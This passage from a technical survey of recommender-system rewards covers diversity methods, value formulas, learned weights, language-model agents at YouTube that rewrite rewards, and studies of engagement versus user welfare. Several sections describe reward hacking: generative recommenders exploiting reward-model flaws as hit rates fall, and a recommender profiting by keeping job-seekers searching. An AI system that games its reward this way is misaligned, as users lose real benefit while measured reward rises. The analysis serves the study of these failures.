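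Both MMR and the DPP can select items of low relevance just because the items differ from those already chosen. Once A is chosen, an item with no similarity to A beats B if its relevance is above 0.44 under MMR or 0.27 under the DPP. If λ drops to 0.5, B's MMR score falls to −0.05, so even an item with no relevance beats it if that item has no similarity to A. This cannot happen under the DPP, because an item with no relevance has an arrow of zero length, which spans no area with A's.

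Comparing every possible set is impractical, because there are about 2.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> ways to choose 10 items from 500 candidates. Systems therefore usually add one item at a time. *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity* (Chen, 2018) made this much faster and added an option to require variety only among nearby items. That option suits a long feed, where few people would mind a second cooking video fifty places after the first.

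YouTube trained a determinantal point process (DPP) on examples of what users preferred, so that the company didn't have to specify by hand how much similarity was too much. *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* (Wilhelm, Ramanathan and Gillenwater, 2018) reports "substantial" short-term and long-term increases in engagement on the live homepage. The paper also warns that recommendations can easily seem worse if the model's definition of diversity doesn't match users' perception.

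### In re-ranking or in the reward

Engineers usually apply MMR and DPPs during re-ranking, so they can change the amount of variety without retraining the models that score the items, and the rule applies to every list. But re-ranking can't add variety that retrieval didn't supply. If all 500 candidates are football clips, re-ranking can only choose among football clips.

One solution is to add variety at retrieval. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes an extra source of candidates for the Chinese shopping app Dewu. It predicts up to 16 new interests for each user from recent searches and retrieves 40 items for each. By Dewu's measure, 26.5% of these items were novel, compared with 16.2% from the other sources, so most of them were still familiar. In a live test, two measures of novelty rose by 4.62% and 4.85%, while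 engagement measures rose by at most 0.3%.

Another approach adds diversity to the reward in reinforcement learning. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Modeling User Novelty-Seeking Intent in Recommender Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which one part sets a general policy for each session and another picks the items. The reward for a session is its average rating plus the average dissimilarity of its items. The reward for an item is its rating plus its difference from the last item the user consumed. If ratings run from 1 to 5 and dissimilarity from 0 to 1, a session with an average rating of 4.0 and an average dissimilarity of 0.2 has a reward of 4.2. A session with 3.7 and 0.6 has a reward of 4.3, so the system learns to favour the more varied session despite its lower average rating.

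A system trained this way can learn when people want variety, for example after several episodes of one series, whereas re-ranking with a fixed λ applies the same rule to everyone at all times. However, a reward doesn't guarantee variety in any particular list, and changing its weights requires retraining. The system can also exploit the formula. If it alternates between football and opera, every item is very different from the last one, but the user still sees only two subjects. *OxygenREC-v2* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that diversity and other terms in such rewards conflict, so balancing them is a separate problem. Tests of the session-based system used simulations and existing datasets, so they don't show how people would respond to it.

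### What happens when only listening counts

A Spotify experiment shows how a recommender can affect variety even when variety isn't part of its objective. In spring 2019, Holtz and colleagues studied 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. They split the users into two groups, and for two weeks both groups saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try". For one group, a model chose the podcasts using each user's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country.

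Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9%. To measure the variety of each person's listening, Holtz and colleagues used *Shannon entropy*:

$$H=-\sum_c s_c\ln s_c$$

where s<sub>c</sub> is the share of the person's streams in category c. It is 0 for someone who listens only to comedy and 0.69 for someone who divides their streams equally between comedy and sport. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51% lower in the personalised group.

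This comparison alone doesn't show that personalisation narrowed anyone's listening. Personalisation also attracted people who would otherwise have played nothing, and someone who tries a single comedy podcast has an entropy of zero. The researchers therefore estimated the effect separately for people who would have listened in either group. Their entropy fell by 0.070, almost the same as the overall difference of 0.071. They also played slightly fewer podcasts, which may explain part of the fall.

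Individuals heard a narrower range of categories and had less in common with each other. A measure of how far each person's mix of categories was from the group's average rose by 5.96%. The effects were smaller in other parts of the app, such as search and users' libraries, where both groups had the same recommendations. Streams from those parts rose by 10.47%, and the entropy of those streams was 3.31% lower.

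Holtz and colleagues cite a 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar that had a different result. Recommendations left individual variety unchanged or raised it, but reduced variety across all customers. That study measured the spread of sales across products, not categories, and used a different algorithm in a different setting. A reward for engagement therefore doesn't always narrow what people consume, and an operator has to measure the effect of its own system.

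### Tests that add variety

Wang and colleagues tested a more flexible form of variety on YouTube's homepage. Their system estimates whether a person currently wants familiar creators or new ones. To fill the second place, it imagines that the person has rejected the video in the first. Suppose the system starts with a 60% chance that the person wants a familiar creator, and the first video would satisfy half of the people who do. After the imagined rejection, Bayes' rule gives

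$$P(\text{familiar}\mid\text{rejected})=\frac{0.6\times0.5}{0.6\times0.5+0.4}=0.43$$

The chance that the person wants a new creator therefore rises from 40% to 57%, and a video from a new creator becomes more likely to rank second. The system multiplies each video's existing quality score by the chance that the video satisfies the person, raised to the power γ. At the chosen setting of γ = 0.02, doubling that chance raises the score by only 1.4%, so variety mainly affects the order of videos of similar quality.

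The change increased daily users by 0.05% and YouTube's measure of user enjoyment by 0.09%. People also watched a wider range of topics and returned more often to creators they had just discovered. When Wang and colleagues raised γ from 0.005 to 0.04, diversity and novelty rose steadily and predicted relevance fell. Daily users peaked at a γ of around 0.02. The exact peak is uncertain because the effects are so small, but the result suggests that adding variety brings people back only up to a point.

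The pass Culture test shows how large the drawbacks of a stronger diversity objective can be. The test ran for ten days with about 400,000 users. For each person, a determinantal point process (DPP) chose up to 60 items from the 1,000 that retrieval had found. One version took the person's tastes into account, and the other selected only for variety.

| Measure | No DPP | DPP with personal relevance | DPP with variety only |
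|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 0.54% | 0.34% | 0.29% |
| Volume spanned by the items | 1 | 12 times as large | 15.8 times as large |
| Average novelty score (maximum 6.5) | 3.13 | 3.51 | 3.59 |

Because volume multiplies across items, the twelvefold increase in a list of 60 means that each item multiplied the volume by about 4% more than before, on average (12<sup>1/60</sup> = 1.04). The novelty score, which uses categories that people would recognise, rose by only 12%.

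The app is meant to broaden young people's cultural habits, which a recommendation can only do if someone takes it up. Multiplying the click rate by the average novelty score gives a rough measure of this. It falls from 1.69 points per 100 recommendations without the DPP to 1.19 when the DPP includes personal relevance and 1.04 when it uses variety alone. This measure assumes that clicked items were as novel as the average recommendation, and it doesn't cover bookings. Even so, it seems that with the DPP the app offered more novelty and people accepted less of it. Ibrahim and colleagues plan to give relevance more weight.

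Two other tests also found lower click rates with more diverse recommendations. In *FedFlex* (2025), a small live study of television recommendations, MMR lowered click rates for both recommenders tested. Catalogue coverage rose for one and fell for the other, and most participants had no clear preference between the ordinary and more varied lists. In *Beyond Centralization* (2026), a 53-day test in which users could turn on a more diverse ranking, click rates were 62.1% with it and 65.4% without. Click rates don't measure whether users valued having the option. The paper suggests offering diversity as a setting that users control.

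### Motives and formulas

An operator may want variety for several reasons, and a formula that suits one can miss another entirely.

| Motive | What the operator needs to know | Suitable measure | Measure that could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Does the list seem repetitive to this user? | Intra-list distance, checked against users' opinions | Catalogue coverage |
| Retention | Do people find new interests that last? | Repeat visits to newly discovered creators | Intra-list distance |
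| Fair exposure | Do less popular creators reach an audience? | Gini coefficient across all creators, including those with no exposure | Calibration |
| Civic pluralism | Do people see different viewpoints or forms of culture? | Share of each viewpoint or form | Distance between item descriptions |

If every user gets the same ten videos on ten subjects, each list is varied but only ten creators get any exposure. A news feed with one party's views on schools, farming and defence varies by subject but not by viewpoint. A diversity formula based on subject would give a low score to articles by five parties about one tax, although a voter might need exactly that range of views.

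Pinterest diversifies its search results and recommendations for a different reason, to represent people with different skin tones. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how it does this both at retrieval and in ranking, where it uses a determinantal point process (DPP). Diversity improved, and measures of usefulness either stayed the same or improved. A general measure of visual similarity could have counted a change of background as variety even if every picture showed people with the same skin tone.

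For retention, Kuaishou uses a "valid interest number", described in *ConAlign* (2026), which counts the categories in which a user has given enough positive feedback over seven days. Showing someone a new category doesn't raise the number unless they respond well to it. In a live test, the number rose by 0.097% and daily users by 0.069%. The measure reflects viewing volume as well as variety, because someone who watches more will reach the threshold in more categories.

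Models often judge how similar items are by comparing their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the items' content, but differences between embeddings may mean little to users. Li and colleagues point out that companies usually define diversity by their own business categories, which don't necessarily match the codes that generative recommenders use for items. Fifty recommendations from one such model contained, on average, only about 12 different codes at the broadest level. Increasing that number wouldn't necessarily add subjects that users would recognise as new.

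### When variety stops paying

Most companies keep variety only as long as it helps engagement or retention. Wang and colleagues found that YouTube's diversity measures were still rising at the strongest setting they tried, but they highlight results from the setting with the most daily users. That choice makes sense if the goal is retention, but it treats variety only as a means. By the same standard, a later model that retained more users with narrower recommendations would be an improvement.

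Netflix also has long-term reasons to value variety. Zielnicki and colleagues argue that a wider spread of viewing lets members benefit from more of the catalogue, and they cite research linking this variety to long-term satisfaction. In one study, Spotify users with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become subscribers. As with the surrogates for retention, this link doesn't prove that variety was the cause.

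Fair exposure and civic pluralism may never raise retention. An operator that wants them for their own sake could set a minimum, such as three items in every ten from outside a user's usual categories, and then choose the most relevant items that meet it. The operator would keep the minimum even when engagement fell, and could measure how many clicks were lost by comparing these users with a group that had no minimum.

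## Combining the sources into one reward

Most operators want sales, return visits, satisfied users and variety from the same list, so they have to decide how much of one to give up for another. They usually do this in the value formula, which in its simplest form is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(i)=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(i)$$

Here p<sub>k</sub>(i) is the predicted probability that the user will respond to item i in way k, and w<sub>k</sub> is the number of points the operator gives that response. The score is the expected number of points from showing the item. Predicted survey answers and quality scores can be added to the sum in the same way as clicks. Cunningham and colleagues report that full formulas often have hundreds of further terms and adjustments for context.

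Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking item A and a 1% chance of replying to it. For item B, the chances are 5% and 3%. If a like is worth 1 point and a reply 10, A scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 and B scores 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, so B ranks first. If a reply is worth only 5 points, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.20, so A ranks first. The two tie when a reply is worth 7.5 points. The value the company assigns to a reply can therefore change the ranking even when the predictions stay the same.

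An error in the predictions can have the same effect as a change in the weights. If the model predicts twice as many replies as people write, a weight of 5 works like a weight of 10, and B wins after all. A formula that multiplies the predictions avoids this. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *An Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Customized for Multi-Task Fusion*, describe one from the short-video section of Tencent News, a Chinese news app:

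$$\text{score}(i)=\prod_k \big(p_k(i)+b_k\big)^{a_k}$$

The power a<sub>k</sub> acts as a weight. If the constants b<sub>k</sub> are zero, doubling every reply prediction multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves the order unchanged. But one prediction close to zero pulls the whole score towards zero, however high the others are. A positive b<sub>k</sub> reduces this effect.

### Weights at Facebook and X

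Facebook's formula became known as "meaningful social interactions". *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) cites an article by Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus whose title gives two of the formula's weights, "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'". With those weights, a 2% chance of an angry reaction adds as much to a post's score as a 10% chance of a like.

In 2021 Facebook stopped raising the rank of political posts based on predicted comments and shares. In the earlier example, removing the weight on replies would put A ahead by 0.20 to 0.05. Two other platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up also changed their ranking for political and health content. Several participants had found that engagement and quality conflict more strongly on those subjects than elsewhere. A comment on a recipe may therefore deserve a different weight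 from a comment on an election story, which a single formula for all posts cannot provide.

The recommendation code that Twitter (now X) published in 2023 gives negative weights to responses such as blocking. These responses are rare, so their weights have to be large to affect the total score. For example, a block with a 0.1% chance of happening needs a weight of −100 to cancel a 10% chance of a like worth 1 point.

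A published formula can also go out of date quickly. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported on October 20, 2026, that Musk had announced two changes to the main feed so that it would no longer rely primarily on signals such as likes, reposts and replies.

### Learning weights from experiments and logs

A company can choose weights by testing them on users, but it can test only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Three possible values for each of 18 weights give about 387 million combinations, and it can take millions of people to detect a small change in return visits. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on the best way to estimate which weights maximise retention.

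Logs provide much more data and therefore more precise estimates, but unrecorded differences between users bias those estimates. Suppose half of all visits come from devoted users, who comment on 10% of visits and return the next day after 90% of them. The other half come from casual users, who comment on 2% of visits and return after 30%. Commenting has no effect on whether anyone returns, yet people return after 80% of visits with a comment and 59% of those without one. An engineer who attributed this difference to commenting would give comments a large weight. Comparing devoted users only with each other would remove the bias here, but it would not remove bias from a cause missing from the logs, such as a free evening.

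Ranking also distorts the logs. Suppose engagement and quality are unrelated across all posts, and the feed shows only posts with a high combined score. A post with low predicted engagement then appears only if its quality is high, so the two seem to conflict among the posts people see. Engineers who estimate the trade-off from those posts will get it wrong.

A common theme in the workshop participants' experience was that active responses deserve more weight than passive ones if the goal is retention. Their examples were a long comment compared with a short one, a repost with added text compared with a bare repost, and deliberate steps such as bookmarking an item or following its creator.

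### Limits in place of weights

Few people could say how many likes should make up for one complaint. Setting a limit is easier, for example to maximise watch time without letting complaints rise by more than 1%. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* gives a similar rule as an example of a safety limit at YouTube.

A limit on one measure, such as complaints, still implies a weight for it relative to the others. If relaxing the limit slightly would bring 50 more hours of viewing for each additional complaint, the operator is treating one complaint as at least as bad as losing 50 hours. The advantage of a limit is that nobody has to choose this weight in advance, and it adjusts when the predictions or the content change.

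However, as long as complaints stay within the limit, raising or lowering them does not change the reward. If the limit applies to each change separately, small increases also add up. Ten changes in a row that each raise complaints by 0.9% would all pass, but together they would raise complaints by 9.4%. A comparison group that receives none of the changes would reveal the total increase.

### Letting a model choose the weights

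*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* treats the weights themselves as actions. The platform varies them at random, records an overall reward such as retention or growth, and learns which weights to use. The method chooses the setting with the highest lower bound, because the highest estimate among many is often high by chance. Suppose one setting appears to raise retention by 0.5%, give or take 0.2, and another by 0.9%, give or take 1.0. The method picks the first because its lower bound is 0.3%, compared with −0.1% for the second. According to the paper, the usual way of calculating such bounds is too optimistic, so the method includes a correction.

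Liu and colleagues use reinforcement learning to choose different weights for each user and request. The state is the user's profile and history, the action is a set of powers and constants for the multiplicative formula, and the reward is

$$r=\sum_k w_k v_k$$

where the v's are what the user then did, including watch time, likes, shares and "valid consumption", meaning videos watched for more than 10 seconds. The system tries to maximise the total over a whole session. Older methods such as grid search, which tries combinations one after another, gave every user the same weights and considered only the immediate response.

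Very unusual weights give real users a bad feed, so the system adds only small random changes to its current weights. It then trains on the results and repeats this five times, each time starting from the improved weights. During training, it penalises weights outside the range it has tried. It also uses 24 networks to estimate the value of each choice, and penalises choices for which their estimates differ.

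In a live test, valid consumption rose by 4.64% and time spent by 1.74%. Both are close to what the reward contains, so the test shows that the optimiser works but reveals little about whether the reward was good. The system's own reward also still needs the weights w<sub>k</sub>, which Liu and colleagues set by analysing how each behaviour correlates with time spent. This analysis can suffer from the same bias as the comments in the earlier example. Kuaishou's RLUR also chooses weights by reinforcement learning, but it relies partly on the time until the user's next visit, so it depends less on such weights.

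### Language-model agents that write rewards

YouTube now uses language-model agents to rewrite the reward, a job that previously took engineers months of trial and error. One agent, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, queries the logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer. It then edits the code that defines the reward and has a ranking model trained on the new version. Once a day, a second agent ranks the candidates, chooses which to test live, and ends tests that look unpromising. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the final results.

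The first agent compares rewards using a separate check, such as how well a model's scores match which videos people watched for a long time. It can't compare them by how accurately the model learns to predict each one, because a reward that counts only clicks would score better than one that combines clicks and satisfaction just by being easier to predict. However, a check based on long viewing favours rewards that promote it, even before a live test begins.

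One of the agent's rewards multiplied the existing formula by a new factor for whether the user was actively engaging with the site. It raised YouTube's main company-wide metric by 0.05% (95% confidence interval 0.02% to 0.08%). The agents also tuned four settings of an existing reward in two weeks. Engineers had tried for several months without finding values that improved both the company-wide metric and the metric for that part of the site. The agents' values raised the company-wide metric by another 0.05% (0.01% to 0.08%).

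The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 for engineers, and the language model cost about $20,000 over six months. Running more experiments produces more chance findings. If 100 useless changes were each tested live at the usual 5% significance level, two or three would appear to be improvements. Repeating the successful tests would remove most of these. The agents also don't choose the metric they try to raise, so a flaw in that metric would spread through the system faster than before.

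### Reward models for generative recommenders

A value formula can only rank items that retrieval has already found. A generative recommender produces the items itself, as short sequences of codes, so engineers have to build the reward into the model or into the way it generates them. They usually train the model to imitate the logs and then tune it with reinforcement learning.

In a common method called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model generates a group of items for the same user, and a reward model scores each one. The reward model is often the company's existing ranking model. Training then makes items with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to the *advantage*

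$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\text{average reward in the group}}{\text{standard deviation in the group}}$$

If four items score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. If they score 0.402, 0.403, 0.404 and 0.407, the advantages are the same. The method therefore reacts as strongly to tiny differences, which may be noise, as to large ones.

The KuaiRecV2 benchmark uses a different kind of reward, which compares each generated video with what a user did in the logs. Li and colleagues list these terms and weights:

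| Term | What it rewards or penalises | Listed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Generating the same video as in the log | 5 |
| Partial match | Getting the opening codes right | 1 |
| Positive behaviour | A long view | 10 |
| Interaction | A like, follow, forward, comment, search or profile visit | 10 |
| Negative behaviour | A "hate" response | 1 |
| Similar meaning | Closeness to the logged video's content | 0.2 (not used in the main setting) |

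Each video has eight codes, ordered from general to specific. A generated video that matches the first three codes and then differs gets a partial-match score of 3/8. One with only the first code wrong gets zero, because matching starts at the first code and stops at the first mistake. If the behaviour weights are added to the sum directly, it takes ten "hate" responses to cancel one like, although "hate" is much rarer.

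Li and colleagues trained a model on 19 days of logs and compared several ways to continue training it. Reinforcement learning improved its results on day 20. On day 21, when new videos replaced some of the old ones, the version that continued with reinforcement learning alone got much worse. Alternating reinforcement learning with ordinary training on the logs worked better. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward items the model already generates, so the model learns little about new videos it never generates.

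### Higher rewards and fewer hits

Two 2026 studies from the Chinese shopping company JD.com measured cases in which the reward rose while the recommendations got worse. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, describe a different system from Netflix's model of the same name. Its reward model gave fairly good scores to some products that had nothing to do with the user's interests. The team therefore added a gate, which sets the reward to zero if a product's relevance is below a threshold:

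$$r=\begin{cases}\text{preference score} & \text{if relevance}>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares training on the reward alone with training on a fixed mixture of the reward and imitation of the logs. The *hit rate* in the table is the share of cases in which the model generated the product the user chose.

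| Study | Training | Reward | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GenRec* (top 50) | Before reinforcement learning | 0.103 | 71.9% |
| | Without the gate | 0.107 | 70.2% |
| | With the gate | 0.121 | 74.4% |
| Xu and colleagues (top 10) | Before reinforcement learning | 0.198 | 11.0% |
| | Reward alone | 0.216 | 10.4% |
| | Fixed mixture with imitation | 0.239 | 11.1% |

In both studies, the least restricted training raised the reward and lowered the hit rate. Adding a restriction improved both the reward and the hit rate. The studies share several researchers, so they are not fully independent confirmation.

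Checking whether the model's outputs were valid would have missed the problem in *GenRec*. Without the gate, the share of code sequences that matched no real product fell from 4.96% before reinforcement learning to 1.96% after it. The same check would have worked in Xu and colleagues' test, because invalid outputs rose from 0.08% to 0.89%.

The hit rate is based on logs of what users chose from an older system's recommendations, so a better product that nobody saw counts as a miss. A small fall in the hit rate therefore doesn't prove that users would have been less satisfied, and the ungated version of GenRec had no live test. In a month-long live test, the gated version raised clicks by 9.5% and transactions by 8.7% compared with the existing system, while the version without reinforcement learning raised them by 8.5% and 7.3%.

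The training method, rather than the reward, can also lower the hit rate. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* that GRPO limits how strongly it promotes an item but not how strongly it demotes one. If the model has recently become ten times as likely to generate an item that then gets a poor score, the correction can be ten times the normal size, and a few such items can dominate training. Their alternative limits both. But such instability alone is a poor explanation for the JD.com results, because the reward rose steadily in the test by Xu and colleagues.

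### When to trust the reward model

A ranking model learns from products that people have seen, so its scores are less reliable for the other products a generative model can produce. When Tang and colleagues, also at JD.com, trained a generative model against a ranking model's scores, it ordered products better but did not find more of the right ones. Its hit rate for the single top item rose from 4.62% to 5.54%, while its rate for the top 512 slipped from 43.24% to 43.09%.

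The earlier reward also combined conflicting terms for valid format, order, ranking score and diversity, with weights set by hand. OxygenREC-v2 removes the reward model. Engineers specify the response they want (a click, an addition to the basket or an order), and the model generates products for that response. Its remaining reward is the weighted share of codes that match what the user chose. The model reached 5.64% for the top item and 44.14% for the top 512.

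The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the reward model. Telling the recommender which response to aim for and giving valuable responses more weight in ordinary training had already raised the top-512 rate to 43.82%. The new system also still needs hand-set weights to make orders count for more than clicks and to balance three parts of its final training stage.

Xu and colleagues kept the reward model but tried to identify when it helps. For each user, they took 50 products from the generative model, ranked them with each model, and compared the positions of the product the user chose. Its average position was 15.8 with the generative model and 15.3 with the reward model, so the reward model barely improved the ranking. With 128 products, the reward model did slightly worse than the generative model.

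The reward model seemed much more useful in hard cases, where the generative model had ranked the chosen product outside its top third. There it moved the product up by 11.4 places, from 30.1 to 18.7. But a random order would put the product at about position 25, so roughly 5 of the 11 places come from selecting cases in which the generative model did badly. A second condition, that the reward model must place the chosen product near the top and irrelevant ones near the bottom, doubled the improvement to 23 places. This condition selects cases where the reward model did well, so a larger improvement was almost guaranteed.

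The training results are better evidence. The researchers' method, AdaGRPO, uses the reward only when both conditions hold, and otherwise trains the model only to imitate the logs. In the analysis with 50 products, 11.6% of cases met both conditions. AdaGRPO's hit rate was 11.6%, compared with 11.1% for the fixed mixture, and invalid outputs fell from 0.59% to 0.27%. In a one-week live test, AdaGRPO raised effective product-page views by 0.43%. The fixed mixture produced no significant change in this measure in an earlier two-week test, but the tests are hard to compare because they ran on different dates.

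The conditions require knowing what the user chose, so AdaGRPO can check the reward model only where the logs record that choice. It cannot tell whether the model's score is reliable for products the user was never shown, which is where a reward model could be most useful.

### Stronger optimisers

A reward model that is wrong about one product in a thousand may do little harm if the recommender mostly follows past behaviour. The same model can ruin the recommendations if the recommender searches hard for the highest reward. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, give a formula from a system at Kuaishou that makes the reason clear. Let p<sub>j</sub> be the original model's probability of choosing option j, and r<sub>j</sub> the option's reward. The new probabilities q<sub>j</sub> should bring a high reward without departing too far from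 the original ones, so the system maximises

$$\sum_j q_j\left(r_j-\beta\,\ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}\right)$$

The logarithm measures how far each probability has moved, and β sets how much that costs. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

$$q_j\propto p_j\,e^{r_j/\beta}$$

A large β leaves the original model almost unchanged. As β shrinks, the reward takes over.

In a simple example, the original model chooses among three videos. It picks an ordinary video (true value 0.3) 80% of the time and a better one (true value 0.6) 19.9% of the time. It picks a worthless third video 0.1% of the time. The reward is correct for the first two videos but gives the third a score of 1.

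| Strength of the reward | Chance of the worthless video | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| β = 0.2 | 1.9% | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| β = 0.1 | 18.6% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| β = 0.05 | 93.7% | 0.97 | 0.04 |

At first the reward works as intended and shifts choices from the ordinary video to the better one. Between β = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the reward rises by a third with no gain in true value. After that, the system recommends almost nothing but the video that the reward model overrates. The reward model is the same in every row, and anyone who looked only at the average reward would choose the last row.

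Searching through more candidates has a similar effect. If all candidates are equally good and the reward has random errors, the candidate with the largest error in its favour wins. That error averages about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 candidates and about 3.2 with 1,000. More training can also worsen the problem. When Xu and colleagues tried to scale up reinforcement learning by the standard method, the model increasingly exploited flaws in the reward and its hit rate fell sharply. They therefore used only about 175,000 user histories, although the company's ordinary training uses around 100 million.

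Yang and colleagues' system applies the reward as the model generates each code, without changing the model. Operators can therefore change β or the reward's weights without retraining. They still need a measure other than the reward to decide when to make such changes.

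## Evidence on engagement rewards and user welfare

Platforms can't record user welfare in their logs, so a reward based on engagement helps users only to the extent that engagement and welfare are correlated. When the correlation is weaker, users gain less from higher engagement, and under some conditions it leaves them worse off.

### What a weak link delivers

Let x be an item's score on the proxy, such as predicted watch time, and let w be the welfare it brings the user. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and let r be the correlation between them. If the relationship is a straight line,

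$$w = r\,x + e$$

where e covers everything about welfare that the proxy misses, and averages zero at every value of x. An item that is z standard deviations above average on the proxy therefore has an expected welfare of only rz.

If the proxy and user welfare both follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 candidates on the proxy typically scores about 3.2 standard deviations above average. Its expected welfare is 1.6 standard deviations above average if the correlation r is 0.5, but only 0.64 if r is 0.2. In the second case, the top-scoring item would be worse for the user than an average item about one time in four. This shortfall is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

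In this calculation, stronger selection for engagement still increases welfare on average as long as r is positive, though by less than the engagement figures suggest. An engagement reward can make people worse off only if the relationship between engagement and welfare reverses somewhere, for example among the items with the highest scores.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives one reason why engagement rewards may work against user welfare. Models predict quick emotional reactions better than considered judgements, because the reactions are more frequent and more alike from person to person. Predicted reactions can therefore have more influence in a value formula, even at equal weights. For example, if the predicted chance of an angry comment ranges from 1% to 15% across posts, while the predicted chance that the user will find a post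 worthwhile ranges only from 58% to 62%, the comment prediction mostly decides the order.

### Impulsive and reflective choice

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a model in which a platform harms its users even though it is trying only to make them happy. The paper introduces the model with the example of a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

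Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who sees one item after another and has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, in which case the user continues without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides. The reflective side stays interested after each item with probability q, and while it is interested, an item is worth v to it on average. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as what the user really wants.

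A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. Once the reflective side has had enough, the impulsive side keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the phases gives

$$\text{length}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\qquad \text{welfare}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

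If the expected welfare is negative, the reflective side doesn't open the app at all, and both figures are zero. Take v = 1.5 and W = 1:

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder to stop | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 4 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Longest possible sessions | 0.83 | 0.90 | 15 | 0 |
| Beyond that point | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
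| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 15 | 7.5 |

Two of these changes lengthen the session to 15 items. One reduces the user's welfare to zero and the other raises it by half, but a platform that measures only session length can't distinguish them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the content that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero welfare. Slightly beyond that point the user quits altogether, which fits the familiar pattern of very heavy users suddenly deleting their accounts.

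Content that is harder to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises by 0.4 for every unit of p. Welfare then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, but falls to zero by the time p reaches about 0.9 and sessions average 18.6 items. Engagement is a good guide to welfare only while welfare is rising, so a team that once confirmed that engagement tracked satisfaction can't assume that it still does.

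In the model, the user's reflective side decides whether to open the app, so a return visit shows that the user expects to gain something, but not how much, because sessions worth 5 and sessions worth 1 bring the user back equally. Even that inference depends on users judging their future sessions correctly, which habitual visitors may not do. The model does not estimate how much of a real feed is chips.

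### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a different problem, in which people care about several things, the system optimises for only some of them, and limited resources force a trade-off. One example is a recommender with four goals: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Each goal has a value, and the total benefit is the sum of the four values. The example represents limited attention and screen space by capping the sum of the values' squares at 100. The highest possible total is 20, reached when each value is 5.

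Suppose a feed starts with low revenue and engagement quality but high diversity and well-being, and the system optimises only the first two goals:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality | Diversity and well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

The first half of the process is a real improvement, so anyone who evaluated the system at that stage would want to continue. After that, the reward keeps rising, but the total falls below where it started.

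In this version, diversity and well-being can't go below zero, which limits the loss. Under the general theorem, optimising any incomplete objective eventually takes the total below any given level, provided that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state of the world that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted goal can fall far enough. Continuing to raise the included goals takes more and more from the omitted ones, until the gains no longer make up for the losses.

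Real recommenders don't optimise to the limit, and some omitted goals may not compete with engagement at all, so the theorem is better read as a warning about which way optimisation can push omitted goals than as a forecast. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that either the system keeps the omitted goals at their current level or people regularly revise the objective to cover whatever matters most. Netflix does something like the second when it changes a proxy that has stopped improving long-term satisfaction. But somebody has to notice when an omitted goal is being harmed, and the paper describes one such goal, community well-being, as extremely hard to measure.

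A reward can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small reward for a step towards a goal can draw a system away from the goal. For example, a recruitment site's recommender might earn 100 points when a user finds a job and 5 points whenever the user looks through promising vacancies. If users who find work then stay away long enough to miss more than 20 such visits, the recommender earns more by keeping them searching. Watch time and return visits are also steps of this kind when the goal is for people to benefit from what they watch.

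### The Twitter audit

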